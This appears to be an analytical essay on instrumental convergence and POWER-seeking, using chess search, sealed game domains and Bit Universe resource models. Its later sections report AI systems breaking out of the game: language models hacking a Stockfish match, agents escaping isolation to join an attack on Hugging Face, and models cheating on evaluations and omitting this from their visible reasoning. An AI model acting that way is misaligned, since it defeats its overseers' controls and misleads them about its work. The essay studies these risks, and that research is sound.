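Levene and Fenner proved that a two-ply search for White favours moves that leave Black fewer replies. Black chooses the reply with the lowest score, and a branch with more replies is more likely to contain it. If White chose both plies, the search would instead favour moves that leave more replies.

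Whether White should leave Black many replies or few depends on Black's goal. Suppose one White move leaves Black a single reply and another leaves three. Each reply ends the game, and each ending has a random value to White.

| How Black replies | White prefers to leave one reply | White prefers to leave three |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the ending that is worst for White | 75% | 25% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
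| Follows a fixed plan that White knows | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses the ending that is best for White | 25% | 75% |

The commenter's rule fits only a Black who cooperates. Minimax assumes a Black who does the opposite.

The theorems on POWER assume an environment that stays the same when the agent's goal changes. A fixed opponent, like the one in Turner's noughts and crosses example, meets this condition. A minimax opponent does not, because Black tries to avoid whatever ending White wants, so swapping two rewards changes Black's replies as well as White's goal. The permutation argument therefore does not apply to chess without a new proof. The domination theorem provides one for some pairs of moves, under the simplifying assumption that all positions at the same depth after a given first move have the same number of moves.

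Counting leaves also fails in deeper searches. If b in the example above left Black only one reply, a would lead to six leaves and b to two, but a search over scores between 0 and 1 would still pick b 55% of the time.

Levene and Fenner conjectured that when many scores are possible, a better measure would be some product of the numbers of choices White has at each level, divided by a similar product for Black. If Black never has a choice, the divisor is 1 and White's product is the number of leaves, so the count for a single player would be a special case.

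The plain ratio matches both versions of the example. Move a has a ratio of 3/2, which is higher than the original b's 2/3 and lower than the changed b's 2. But the ratio can't be the full answer, because a three-ply search ranks a move that gives each side four choices above one that gives each side two, even though both have the same ratio.

### When every move leads to the same tree

Both preferences disappear when the choices after every move have the same structure. Levene and Fenner called trees with the same number of moves at every position "uninteresting" for their purposes, because all moves are then equally probable. Such a preference also disappears for an agent that cares about the exact sequence of its own actions.

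Suppose an agent presses four keys in a row, each either A or B. If it presses A first, the screen goes dark for good and the later presses do nothing. If it presses B first, the screen shows the letter of each later key. The table assumes that the agent gives an independent random value to each thing it cares about.

| What the agent cares about | Possibilities after A | Possibilities after B | Chance that B is best |
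|---|---|---|---|
| The keys it presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |
| Everything the screen shows | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The last thing the screen shows | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

An agent that cares about what it sees usually has a reason to keep the screen on, but one that cares about its own key presses does not, because it can press eight sequences of keys even when the keys have no effect.

The commenter compared an agent of this last kind with a one-ply search, since neither prefers open options. But a one-ply search is indifferent because it evaluates only one leaf for each move, while the agent at the keyboard is indifferent because it considers the same number of sequences, eight, on each side. The agent's correct counterpart is a search of any depth in a uniform tree.

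The keyboard example also suggests an objection to the theorems. One can add a log of the agent's key presses to any environment, which affects nothing else but makes every sequence of presses end in a different state. If the agent can press the same keys in every state, the tree becomes uniform, and random goals over the new states no longer favour keeping the screen on. It seems strange that adding a useless log could remove instrumental convergence.

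But the log doesn't change what any particular agent wants. An agent that cares only about the screen will still usually press B. The log adds many more goals to the count, most of which depend on the record of key presses. A count of goals therefore predicts behaviour only if we have reason to think an agent cares about results rather than the record of how it got them.

A log of moves would not make chess uniform, because the rules allow 20 moves in some positions and three in others. If the rules instead let a player name any two squares, and lose the turn if no legal move connects them, every position would offer 64 × 64 = 4,096 choices. An engine that gave a random score to each list of named squares would then have no preference between moves, but one that scored each position at random would have one, because all the illegal choices lead to the same position.

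Levene and Fenner's model lies between these two ways of counting. It includes only legal moves, but it treats every leaf as distinct, although different orders of moves often reach the same position in chess. Suppose White can play two quiet moves in either order. The model counts two leaves, and the better of their two scores averages 2/3. If White cares only about the final position, there is only one leaf to count, and its score averages 1/2. The model can therefore exaggerate White's freedom in positions with many moves that can be played in any order.

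Choice can still be valuable in a uniform tree. Levene and Fenner describe a 1982 theorem by Dana Nau about trees in which each leaf is randomly a win or a loss. With two moves at every turn, if each leaf has more than about a 38% chance of being a win for the player who moves last, that player's chance of having a forced win approaches 100% as the tree gets deeper. If wins and losses are equally likely at each leaf, that chance is already 98% at ten plies. Moving last is a large advantage in such a tree, but neither player can increase it by choosing one move over another.

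### Scores that last and scores that change

A goal lasts from one decision to the next, but Beal and Smith's engine drew new random numbers each turn. This difference matters in the corridor example, where a very patient agent with a lasting random goal is equally likely to settle in the closet, the hall or the garden.

If the agent instead draws new rewards at every step and acts each time as if they were permanent, it still prefers the hall to the closet two times in three. But at every step in the hall it has an even chance of preferring the garden, and it can't return from there. After ten steps it is still in the hall only about one time in a thousand.

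An agent whose scores are redrawn still prefers open options at each decision, but it is bad at keeping them. An engine with a 90% chance each turn of preserving its right to castle would still lose that right within ten turns about 65% of the time. An agent with a lasting goal may also give up options, but it does so for an outcome it prefers.

A programmer could make the scores last by calculating each one from the position, so that the same position always got the same score. This would still not quite give the engine a goal, because it scores positions several plies ahead and looks further ahead after each move, so it keeps replacing the positions it was playing toward.

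### Outcomes and legal moves

POWER depends on the outcomes an agent can reach, while mobility counts the moves it can make now. Suppose White cares only about the result of the game, and the values of a win, a draw and a loss are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If White has 30 legal moves and all of them lose however Black replies, White can reach only one result, and its value averages 1/2. If White has two legal moves, one that wins and one that draws whatever Black does, White can choose the more valuable result, which averages 2/3.

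The order reverses if White's goal depends on the exact final arrangement of the pieces. Thirty losing moves could lead to 30 different final boards, and the best of 30 random values averages 30/31. Thorstad's Dreamland raises the same difficulty, since dividing a harmless region into more states makes it more attractive.

An agent with a random goal about final boards would also often have a reason to leave Black's pawns alone. A captured pawn can't return, so taking one rules out every final board on which Black still has all eight. An engine that plays for checkmate takes Black's pawns when it safely can, which raises its chance of winning but reduces the number of boards on which the game can end.

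Mobility in chess is therefore a stand-in for the number of moves that are good for a player who wants to win, which is narrower than POWER. It works only when a fair share of legal moves are good.

### POWER with more than one player

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for a single agent. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended it to several players in a project that Turner supervised. Each player receives a goal at random from a distribution that everyone knows. They all choose their actions at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on all the actions and on that player's own goal. A player's POWER is

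POWER<sub>i</sub>(σ) = E[max<sub>a</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>, a, σ<sub>−i</sub>)]

Here σ is the set of strategies the players are using, and σ<sub>−i</sub> is everyone's strategy except player i's. The function f<sub>i</sub> gives the expected reward for taking action a with goal t<sub>i</sub>, and E averages over the goals that player i might have. POWER is thus the highest average reward player i could get if everyone else kept their current strategies, whether or not player i actually achieves it.

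Stavrianos proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. This is because each player's best possible reward is at least as high as the reward they expect, and the expected rewards add up to c. The sum equals c exactly when no player could do better by changing strategy alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

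Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, so c is 0.

| Ann's strategy | Bob's strategy | Ann's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always scissors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always rock | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bob loses every game in the top row, but he has a POWER of 1 because he could beat Ann by switching to paper. When he starts to play at random, his POWER stays the same, but Ann's falls to 0 because he is playing better and she can no longer exploit his mistakes.

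In Stavrianos's example, two beginners play chess. Either could win easily by playing well against the other's mistakes, so both have the POWER to win, although only one will. Between perfect players, total POWER is fixed, so one side can have more only if the other has less.

This is consistent with Slater's view that advantage in chess is a difference between the players, but it does not imply that the difference lies in mobility. For example, giving Black twenty more losing moves would leave both players' POWER unchanged. The theorem also does not cover positions in the middle of a game. Chess fits the theorem if each player writes out a complete plan before the first move, but the theorem then describes the whole game rather than any single position. Stavrianos left games with successive decisions to later work.

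The theorem also doesn't cover players with unrelated goals. A constant sum means that, whatever goals the players have, one player's gain is the others' loss. A sequel, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, places constant-sum games at one extreme and games where all players get the same reward at the other. It describes POWER as scarce in the first kind of game and not scarce, in the relevant sense, in the second.

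Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as in their best case. That requires them to coordinate. Suppose two players each get 1 if both go left, 0.5 if both go right and 0 otherwise. If both are going right, neither gains by switching alone, although both would get 1 if they switched together.

Between the two extremes, the case for restricting other agents is weaker. If Black had a goal unrelated to White's, Black's reply would be no better or worse for White than a random one, and White would have no reason to leave Black one reply rather than three. White would have a reason if Black's replies could block White's later choices, as when two travellers with different destinations both need the same narrow bridge. A general argument for disempowering others would have to show that such conflicts are common, and chess provides no evidence of this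 because its players are always opposed.

On his own site's copy of Stavrianos's post, Turner later repeated his objection to treating reward functions as goals. The objection is weaker for game engines that choose moves by search. A trained network may not end up with its reward function as its goal, but Beal and Smith's program did choose the move with the best score its search could guarantee.

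### What search prefers and what helps a player win

The commenter also cited "suicide chess", in which a player has to force the opponent to checkmate them. The commenter said the first half of such a game looks much like ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position to force anything.

The comment gave no games or counts to support this. It described the aim of a selfmate, but "suicide chess" more often means losing chess, where captures are compulsory. The claim is plausible for selfmates, since White has to restrict Black's moves there too. It is less plausible for losing chess, where an open line for White's bishop can let Black force White to capture a pawn.

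Reversed chess also shows a gap in the commenter's main argument. In Levene and Fenner's model, finished games get random scores like any other leaf. An engine built this way would choose the same moves, with the same probabilities, whether its programmer wanted it to give checkmate or receive it, because the legal moves are the same. It would also play the same way if the first player to run out of moves won, and its preference for mobility would then be a handicap. That a search favors mobility whatever its goal is therefore no evidence that mobility helps to achieve every goal.

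Levene and Fenner kept these questions apart by separately assuming that mobility is valuable, while the commenter inferred its value from the fact that mobility appeared in such a primitive search.

The match between random scores and random goals is exact for a player without an opponent, and so is the loss of any preference in uniform trees. Neither result depends on facts about chess. The domination theorem is equally rigorous, but it concerns a contest, where having more options isn't enough if the opponent gains more too. Beal and Smith had to run matches to learn that mobility helps players win at chess, because that depends on how chess works. Their matches illustrate how open options can serve a goal, but they can't show that options serve most goals, because every game had the same goal.

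## Why power-seeking inside a sealed game stays harmless, and when the seal fails

Ordinary chess engines pursue open lines and extra pieces, but they don't try to get a faster computer, tire out their opponents, or keep the operator from closing the program mid-game. All three would help an engine win. A faster computer, for example, would let it search more moves in the same time. The reasoning behind instrumental convergence therefore implies that an engine should pursue these advantages as readily as it pursues open lines and extra pieces.

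For such an engine, chess is a sealed domain: a task whose states, actions and goal all lie inside a closed set of rules, with no action that affects anything else. Four conditions make up the seal:

1. The engine's search represents only positions on the board.
2. Its only output is a move.
3. What it gains on the board, such as a queen or a strong centre, buys nothing outside the game.
4. Its goal concerns only results on the board, and so do the rewards in any training.

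All four hold for an ordinary engine, so we can't tell which of them matters by watching it play. It helps to imagine one failing at a time.

### Breaking one condition at a time

An engine represents a position by the pieces on their squares and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), which uses engines to judge the chess of language models, calls this "a reduced, abstracted world". The engine's search tree contains only legal moves, so no branch includes the computer losing power or the operator closing the program. The engine therefore doesn't score these events as bad and can't plan to prevent them.

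Suppose a programmer extended the search so that it also predicted how full the computer's memory would be. The engine might then predict that it would run out of memory in a complicated position. It could respond only by choosing moves that led to simpler positions, because moves would still be its only output.

Suppose the engine could send commands to its computer as well as moves, but its search still covered only the board. The search would provide no basis for choosing one command over another, or for sending any. This protection disappears if the engine is trained on wins and losses. An engine that tried commands at random during training might send one that slowed its opponent down and helped it win. Training would then make it send that command more often, even though its search never predicted the effect.

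The third condition separates chess pieces from the resources on Bostrom's list. Money and computing power are useful for many purposes, while a queen is useful only until the game ends. A poker program that plays for real money is different, because whoever controls its winnings can spend them. The third condition explains why a chess engine that dominates the board gains no power over anything else. But a faster computer could still help the engine win, so the condition doesn't explain why the engine leaves its computer alone.

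The fourth condition limits what the engine has reason to do with its moves. AlphaZero learned only from results, and it even played carelessly with its queen once a win was certain. Suppose a chess website trained its engine to keep subscribers playing for as long as possible. The engine would still receive only the board position and send only moves, but training would favour moves that kept people at their screens, perhaps by letting them win a close game after several losses. The engine would influence people through their reactions to its moves, without representing them.

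| What changes | What still holds the engine back | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search also covers the computer | It can send only moves | A move has side effects on the computer |
| Output includes commands to the computer | Search ignores the commands | Training rewards commands that lead to wins |
| Each captured queen buys computing time | Search gives a queen its usual value | Training teaches it that queens are worth more |
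| Training rewards long sessions | It can send only moves | People respond to the moves |

Limiting an engine's output to chess moves contributes most to keeping it harmless, because this restricts both what the engine can plan and what training can teach it, while a narrow search restricts only planning. But the limit is enough only if each move has no effect beyond what the rules of chess give it, and that depends on the people and programs that receive the move.

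### Thinking in terms of chess or of nature

In 2018 two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether every agent that plans towards an imagined future shows instrumental convergence. One offered a chess program as a counterexample. A programmer can easily restrict its planning to chess moves, and then it won't find the plans the thesis would seem to predict, such as resisting being switched off, seeking more computing power, or drugging or hacking its opponent. The same participant doubted that such a restriction would be reliable for a system that dealt with the real world.

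The other participant replied that supporters of the thesis would expect a chess program to show convergence within chess, often taking steps that are useful in many different chess plans. On this view, a dangerous program differs in that it plans in terms of the physical world rather than chess.

The first participant answered with an example from Bostrom, in which a machine asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers, turns the Earth into computing hardware. Bostrom would presumably predict the same for a chess program, whatever terms it planned in. The participant added that instrumental convergence would hardly be an interesting problem if keeping it inside chess were enough to make it harmless.

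The Riemann example is older than Bostrom's work. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

The Riemann example shows that an abstract goal is not enough to seal a domain, since a proof about prime numbers is at least as remote from the physical world as checkmate is. But the machine in the example must also know that it can build computers out of matter, and it must have some way to rearrange matter. A program that searches through lines of symbols for a proof and can only print what it finds lacks both that knowledge and that ability, so it is as closed off as a chess engine. A chess player that understood computers and could operate them would be in the same position as the Riemann machine. The example is a good objection to relying on the fourth condition alone, but it doesn't refute the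 claim that the first two can contain a program.

Omohundro had warned that even a chess program could become dangerous. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, took a stronger position against him. It argued that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it would be "impossible by definition" for a chess program to pursue its goal by stepping outside that space.

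The post made an exception for systems like a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants. If someone taught such a drone chess, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent. Much of Omohundro's warning therefore still applies to any system whose designers gave it a wide range of actions. The argument from definition also covers only what a program searches for. The program's moves could still have effects outside the search space, and training could favour moves that do.

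In 2024 another participant in an online discussion described chess as a bounded, mathematically defined universe in which all the instrumental convergence stays contained. Chess programs gain a little power in the real world because people enjoy playing with them. The participant wrote that language models interact with the real world far more, so a comparable skill at navigating their domain could be concerning.

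People copy, improve and supply computers for engines that play well, and Stockfish has benefited from this more than most. But Stockfish chooses the move with the best score, and whether a move will attract volunteers has no effect on that choice. The volunteers come because of their own interest in chess.

### When an agent takes from a region it does not care about

An engine's objective concerns only the board, but that is not why it leaves the rest of the world alone, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model shows. Thorstad criticised the model for depending on the values assigned to each region.

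At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region of its universe. That action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources. Spending resources in a region can make more actions available there, and some actions add resources to the pool. One region can affect another only through this shared pool.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if each action returns at least the resources it used and at least one brings in something new. They intended the term to cover investments that recover what was put into them, such as solar panels. They proved that if a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and it needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves free, then at least one optimal plan gathers resources there. This shows only that taking the resources doesn't harm the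 agent's goal. The agent has a reason to take them when they make a better result possible elsewhere, which is the case Thorstad summarised.

Their "Bit Universe" makes this easy to calculate. Each region consists of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose there are two regions, the board and the outside. The board has two bits, both 0, and the agent gets one point for each that ends as a 1. The outside also has two bits, both 1.

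Using the board alone, the agent can burn one bit and use the energy to change the other, for a score of 1. If it burns the two bits outside the board instead, it can change both bits on the board and score 2. The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Rules for the outside region | Best score on the board | Outside bits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't care about it and can use its energy | 2 | The agent burns both |
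| The energy is useless on the board | 1 | Burning them gains and costs nothing |
| The agent has no action that affects it | 1 | They survive |
| The agent values each outside bit at 0.4 | 2 | The agent burns both |
| The agent values each outside bit at 0.6 | 1 | They survive |

In the last two rows, leaving the outside bits alone is worth 1 plus the value of both bits, while burning them is worth 2. So the agent leaves them alone only if it values each at more than 0.5.

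A chess engine resembles the agent in the third row. The world outside the board contains computing power that would help the engine win, and the engine's goal assigns no value to the rest of the world. The agent in the first row is in the same circumstances and takes everything, but the engine has no actions that affect the outside region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their model can represent a closed region in this way, and they apply the idea to space travel, where an agent's actions have no effect in distant regions until it has acquired the means to get there.

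*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, applied the model to people. A powerful agent would have a reason to reshape the space people occupy unless its goal gave that space value in itself. This prediction assumes that the agent can act there and would gain more than it used up by doing so.

The model represents computing power awkwardly, though, because it treats the agent as separate from its universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested modeling extra computing power by letting the agent act more often, but they considered this makeshift. They also assumed an agent that always finds the best plan, and acknowledged that their results may have little bearing on what a limited program would find. A chess search is very limited, and could overlook a plan to get a faster computer even if someone gave it the means.

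### Which model describes an engine

Thorstad objected that, under the power-seeking theorems, dividing a harmless region into more states makes it more attractive. The same would happen in Pac-Man if the screen that appears after a ghost catches him stood for an enormous number of different final states. Most reward functions would then favour getting caught.

Turner had already answered a similar objection from several people. He argued that nobody is free to divide up the states like this. An agent receives certain inputs, such as the image on a game screen, and sends certain outputs, such as a direction to move. Once its designers have settled these, the game's responses determine which Markov decision process (MDP) describes the agent's situation, provided that each new input depends only on the last input and output. The ghost's screen could count as a huge number of states only if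 the agent's inputs distinguished that many versions of it, and one can check that they don't.

The Markov decision process (MDP) for an ordinary chess engine contains only positions and moves. It has no state in which the engine has a faster computer, so POWER, Turner's measure of how well an agent can achieve its goals, averaged over many possible goals, covers only what the engine could achieve on the board. Including the computer and the room in the model would add physical detail but no new choices for the engine.

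A critic replied that this only moves the modeller's freedom to an earlier stage, because somebody has to choose the inputs and outputs. Turner accepted that they depend on the design, but maintained that they are not a matter of opinion once the design is fixed. Both points matter for safety, because designers decide where a game's boundary lies but may be mistaken about where they have put it.

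In the same discussion, another reader proposed a chatbot that sells products. Its only output is text, and its reward is the money the customer pays. The reader thought a capable enough chatbot might send a message that manipulated the customer and gave the chatbot control of other resources.

Turner replied with a model in which each state records all the text so far and nothing in the world can stop the agent from adding more. Every message then leads to a tree of the same shape, so no message serves more goals than any other. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't arise, just as it doesn't for an agent that cares about its own key presses.

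The two came to see that they were partly discussing different things. The reader had in mind one goal, concerning the customer's money, and a state that recorded the whole physical world. Turner was asking what most goals over strings of text would favour. He was right that the text alone gives no general reason to seek power, but this doesn't make the salesman harmless, because its reward depends on what the customer does and some messages will earn more than others. The imaginary chess engine that keeps subscribers playing is a milder case of this.

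### The opponent's clock

In 1950, before chess engines existed, Good had proposed moving the boundary of computer chess to include the clock. In the discussion of Slater's paper that MacDonald and colleagues published, he pointed out that following every forcing line might take a machine from a tenth of a second to a hundred years. A machine with a clock would therefore have to examine fewer moves when it was short of time. He suggested a threshold, τ, for how forceful a move must be before the machine examines it, which the machine would raise as its time ran out.

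Good added that a "really clever machine" would also watch its opponent's clock. When the opponent was short of time, the machine might move faster, because players can also think during the other side's turn and a quick move would give the opponent less time to do so.

Suppose the machine has a 60% chance of winning if it searches for a minute and a 57% chance if it moves at once, assuming the opponent plays equally well in both cases. Moving at once also gives the opponent a minute less to think, and the extra mistakes raise the machine's chance from 57% to 63%. The machine should take the minute if it accounts only for the board, but move at once if it also accounts for the opponent's clock and how people play in a hurry.

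The machine's final goal is the same in both cases, but its input now includes a clock and its output now includes when it moves. This gives it a new instrumental goal of depriving its opponent of time. The tactic is legal, and players use it against one another. It is also a mild form of winning by making the opponent think less well, which the first participant in the 2018 exchange said a chess program would never learn to do.

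Good's machine would still be in a sealed domain, though a larger one. Tournament organisers decide whether the clock is part of the game, and the programmer decides whether the engine can use it. Slater found the idea very interesting.

### Winning by crashing the other programs

Good wanted designers to extend the boundary deliberately, but in 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin left a gap in a boundary by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the story in its collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs by copying them, varying the copies at random and keeping those that score best.

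For the final project of Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class, students wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on a board with no edges. Most students submitted programs that searched ahead, but one submitted a neural network evolved with a method that researchers had already used for Othello. The network took the board as input and returned a move.

The move encoding let the network choose extremely distant squares. Evolution produced a network that opened with such a move and won many games this way. The opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

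This player looked sealed by the conditions for an ordinary chess engine. It represented only the board, could send only a move, and was rewarded for winning. It had no information about computer memory or other programs, and made no plan to attack them. Selection kept the networks that named distant squares because those networks won.

The fault lay in how the competition handled the network's move. Under the rules of the game, placing a mark far from all the others only wastes a turn. In the competition, it also crashed the opponent, and the organisers counted that as a win. To apply Turner's argument to this player, we would need an MDP in which a distant move often leads straight to victory, which is not the one the students had designed for. They could have restored the boundary by limiting the size of the board, writing opponents that stored distant marks in little memory, or refusing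 to count a crash as a win. The first two would have changed the effect of a move, and the third would have changed the reward.

In other cases in the collection, a program exploited a mistake without affecting anything outside the game. For example, an evolved player of *Q\*bert* found a sequence of actions that completed the first level without moving on to the second. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

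Correcting one mistake may leave others. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it returned one in which all the atoms occupied the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The algorithm then found low-energy results that broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

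Lehman and colleagues selected surprising stories from 90 submissions, so we can't estimate from them how often evolved programs find such gaps. But the stories do show that a program can find one without having a model of the outside world or intending to reach it.

### Language models told to beat a chess engine

Language models are a harder test of the boundary because they were trained on a great deal of text about computers. In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research asked several of them to beat Stockfish at chess. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a connection that also let them act on the computer running the game.

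The models in the study had little chance of beating Stockfish fairly, because it plays far better than they or any person can, according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). Some models tried to win by getting help from a chess engine or by interfering with the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials.

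Both models can reason at length before they answer, and both broke the rules without encouragement. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, reported that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost never broke the rules at first. After the researchers described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", both broke them more than two-thirds of the time.

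The researchers also gave the models a space to write their reasoning. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This reasoning seems to identify a gap in the wording of the instruction.

Some press accounts described the models as conscious. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* argued that there were more credible explanations, and noted that people had begun to question the researchers' conclusions almost as soon as *Time* reported them, before the study appeared. The researchers made the more modest claim that reasoning models may resort to hacking when a problem is difficult. Morris quoted them as saying that the world was not yet close to a film-style takeover by machines. They worried that companies would deploy AI faster than it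 could be made safe.

The experiment's setup also made rule-breaking more likely, because the models had an almost impossible task, an instruction to win, and access to much more than a chessboard. It shows that some models break the rules under those conditions, but it doesn't measure how often they would in an ordinary game.

The experiment removed the first two of the four conditions, since the models could represent and act on the computer as well as the board. The third made no difference because none of them could have used a queen outside the game. The goal, at least as stated in the instruction, was still to win at chess. The result supports the lesson of the Riemann example, that an agent whose goal is confined to a game may still act outside it if it can reach the goal that way.

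The same problem has had serious effects outside games. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another during a security test found a way to communicate. The report also describes how about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

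### More skill or more access?

In the chess experiment, language models played against Stockfish, and some of them interfered with the game. Stockfish never interfered with anything. It was also far better at chess than the models, so skill at the game can't explain the difference.

Language models have improved at chess since then but remain behind the best engines. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested a specialised model, Queen, against eight engines of varying strength. Queen finished more than 450 rating points above Gemini and more than 600 above Sol, two general-purpose models, but still trailed the Leela engine. Each model played only 32 games, so the exact ratings are uncertain. Even so, general-purpose models are so far behind engines that one with access to the computer would still have more to gain than Stockfish from trying to win by means other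 than chess.

The evolved noughts-and-crosses player supports the same conclusion. It won by naming a distant square on its first move, which crashed its opponents and took no skill at getting five in a row. Even a stronger player would have been harmless on a limited board.

Access is only part of the explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely used their access until the researchers stressed how strong Stockfish was. The new prompt gave them a reason to think that ordinary play would fail, but no new ability or access. A model also needs some computer skill to use its access, which is different from skill at chess. The low success rate of o1-preview suggests that it had only a little computer skill.

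A more recent study allows a rough check on whether greater general ability leads to more rule-breaking. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models security exercises, each with stated rules and an intended way to solve it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the share of runs in which each model broke the rules or took a shortcut the task did not allow.

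| Model | Company | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the one between the top and bottom rows. The stronger models were not more likely to cheat, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) also reported. The institute attributed the differences largely to how the companies had trained their models. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out an effect of ability, and all five were highly capable.

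The institute also found that the models often did not mention cheating in their visible reasoning. o1-preview's note may therefore not explain its behaviour, since a model that wrote no such note might have acted the same way. In one exercise, which a setup mistake had made impossible to complete, a model tried to reach the institute's own systems from a service on the open internet. It failed because the institute had secured them well.

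*CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents from the Center for AI Safety, found much higher rates, probably because its designers planted shortcuts in the tasks. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the models tried to cheat in between 48.2% and 81.5% of cases. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 varied by task, from 5% in certain game-related tasks to 100% in those involving knowledge work, such as writing reports. Its skill and training were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the tasks, including the shortcuts each one offered and how clearly they looked like cheating.

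Later cheating rates reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind the test, said that simple instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, can sometimes control the behaviour. But *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that a model ignored the opportunities the test's designers planted.

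Greater access lets a player affect things beyond the board, but whether it does so depends partly on its training, its instructions and the difficulty of the task. To test the effect of difficulty, researchers could give the same model the same access and vary only the strength of its chess opponent. If it interfered with the game as often against a beginner as against Stockfish, the difficulty of winning fairly would not explain the interference.
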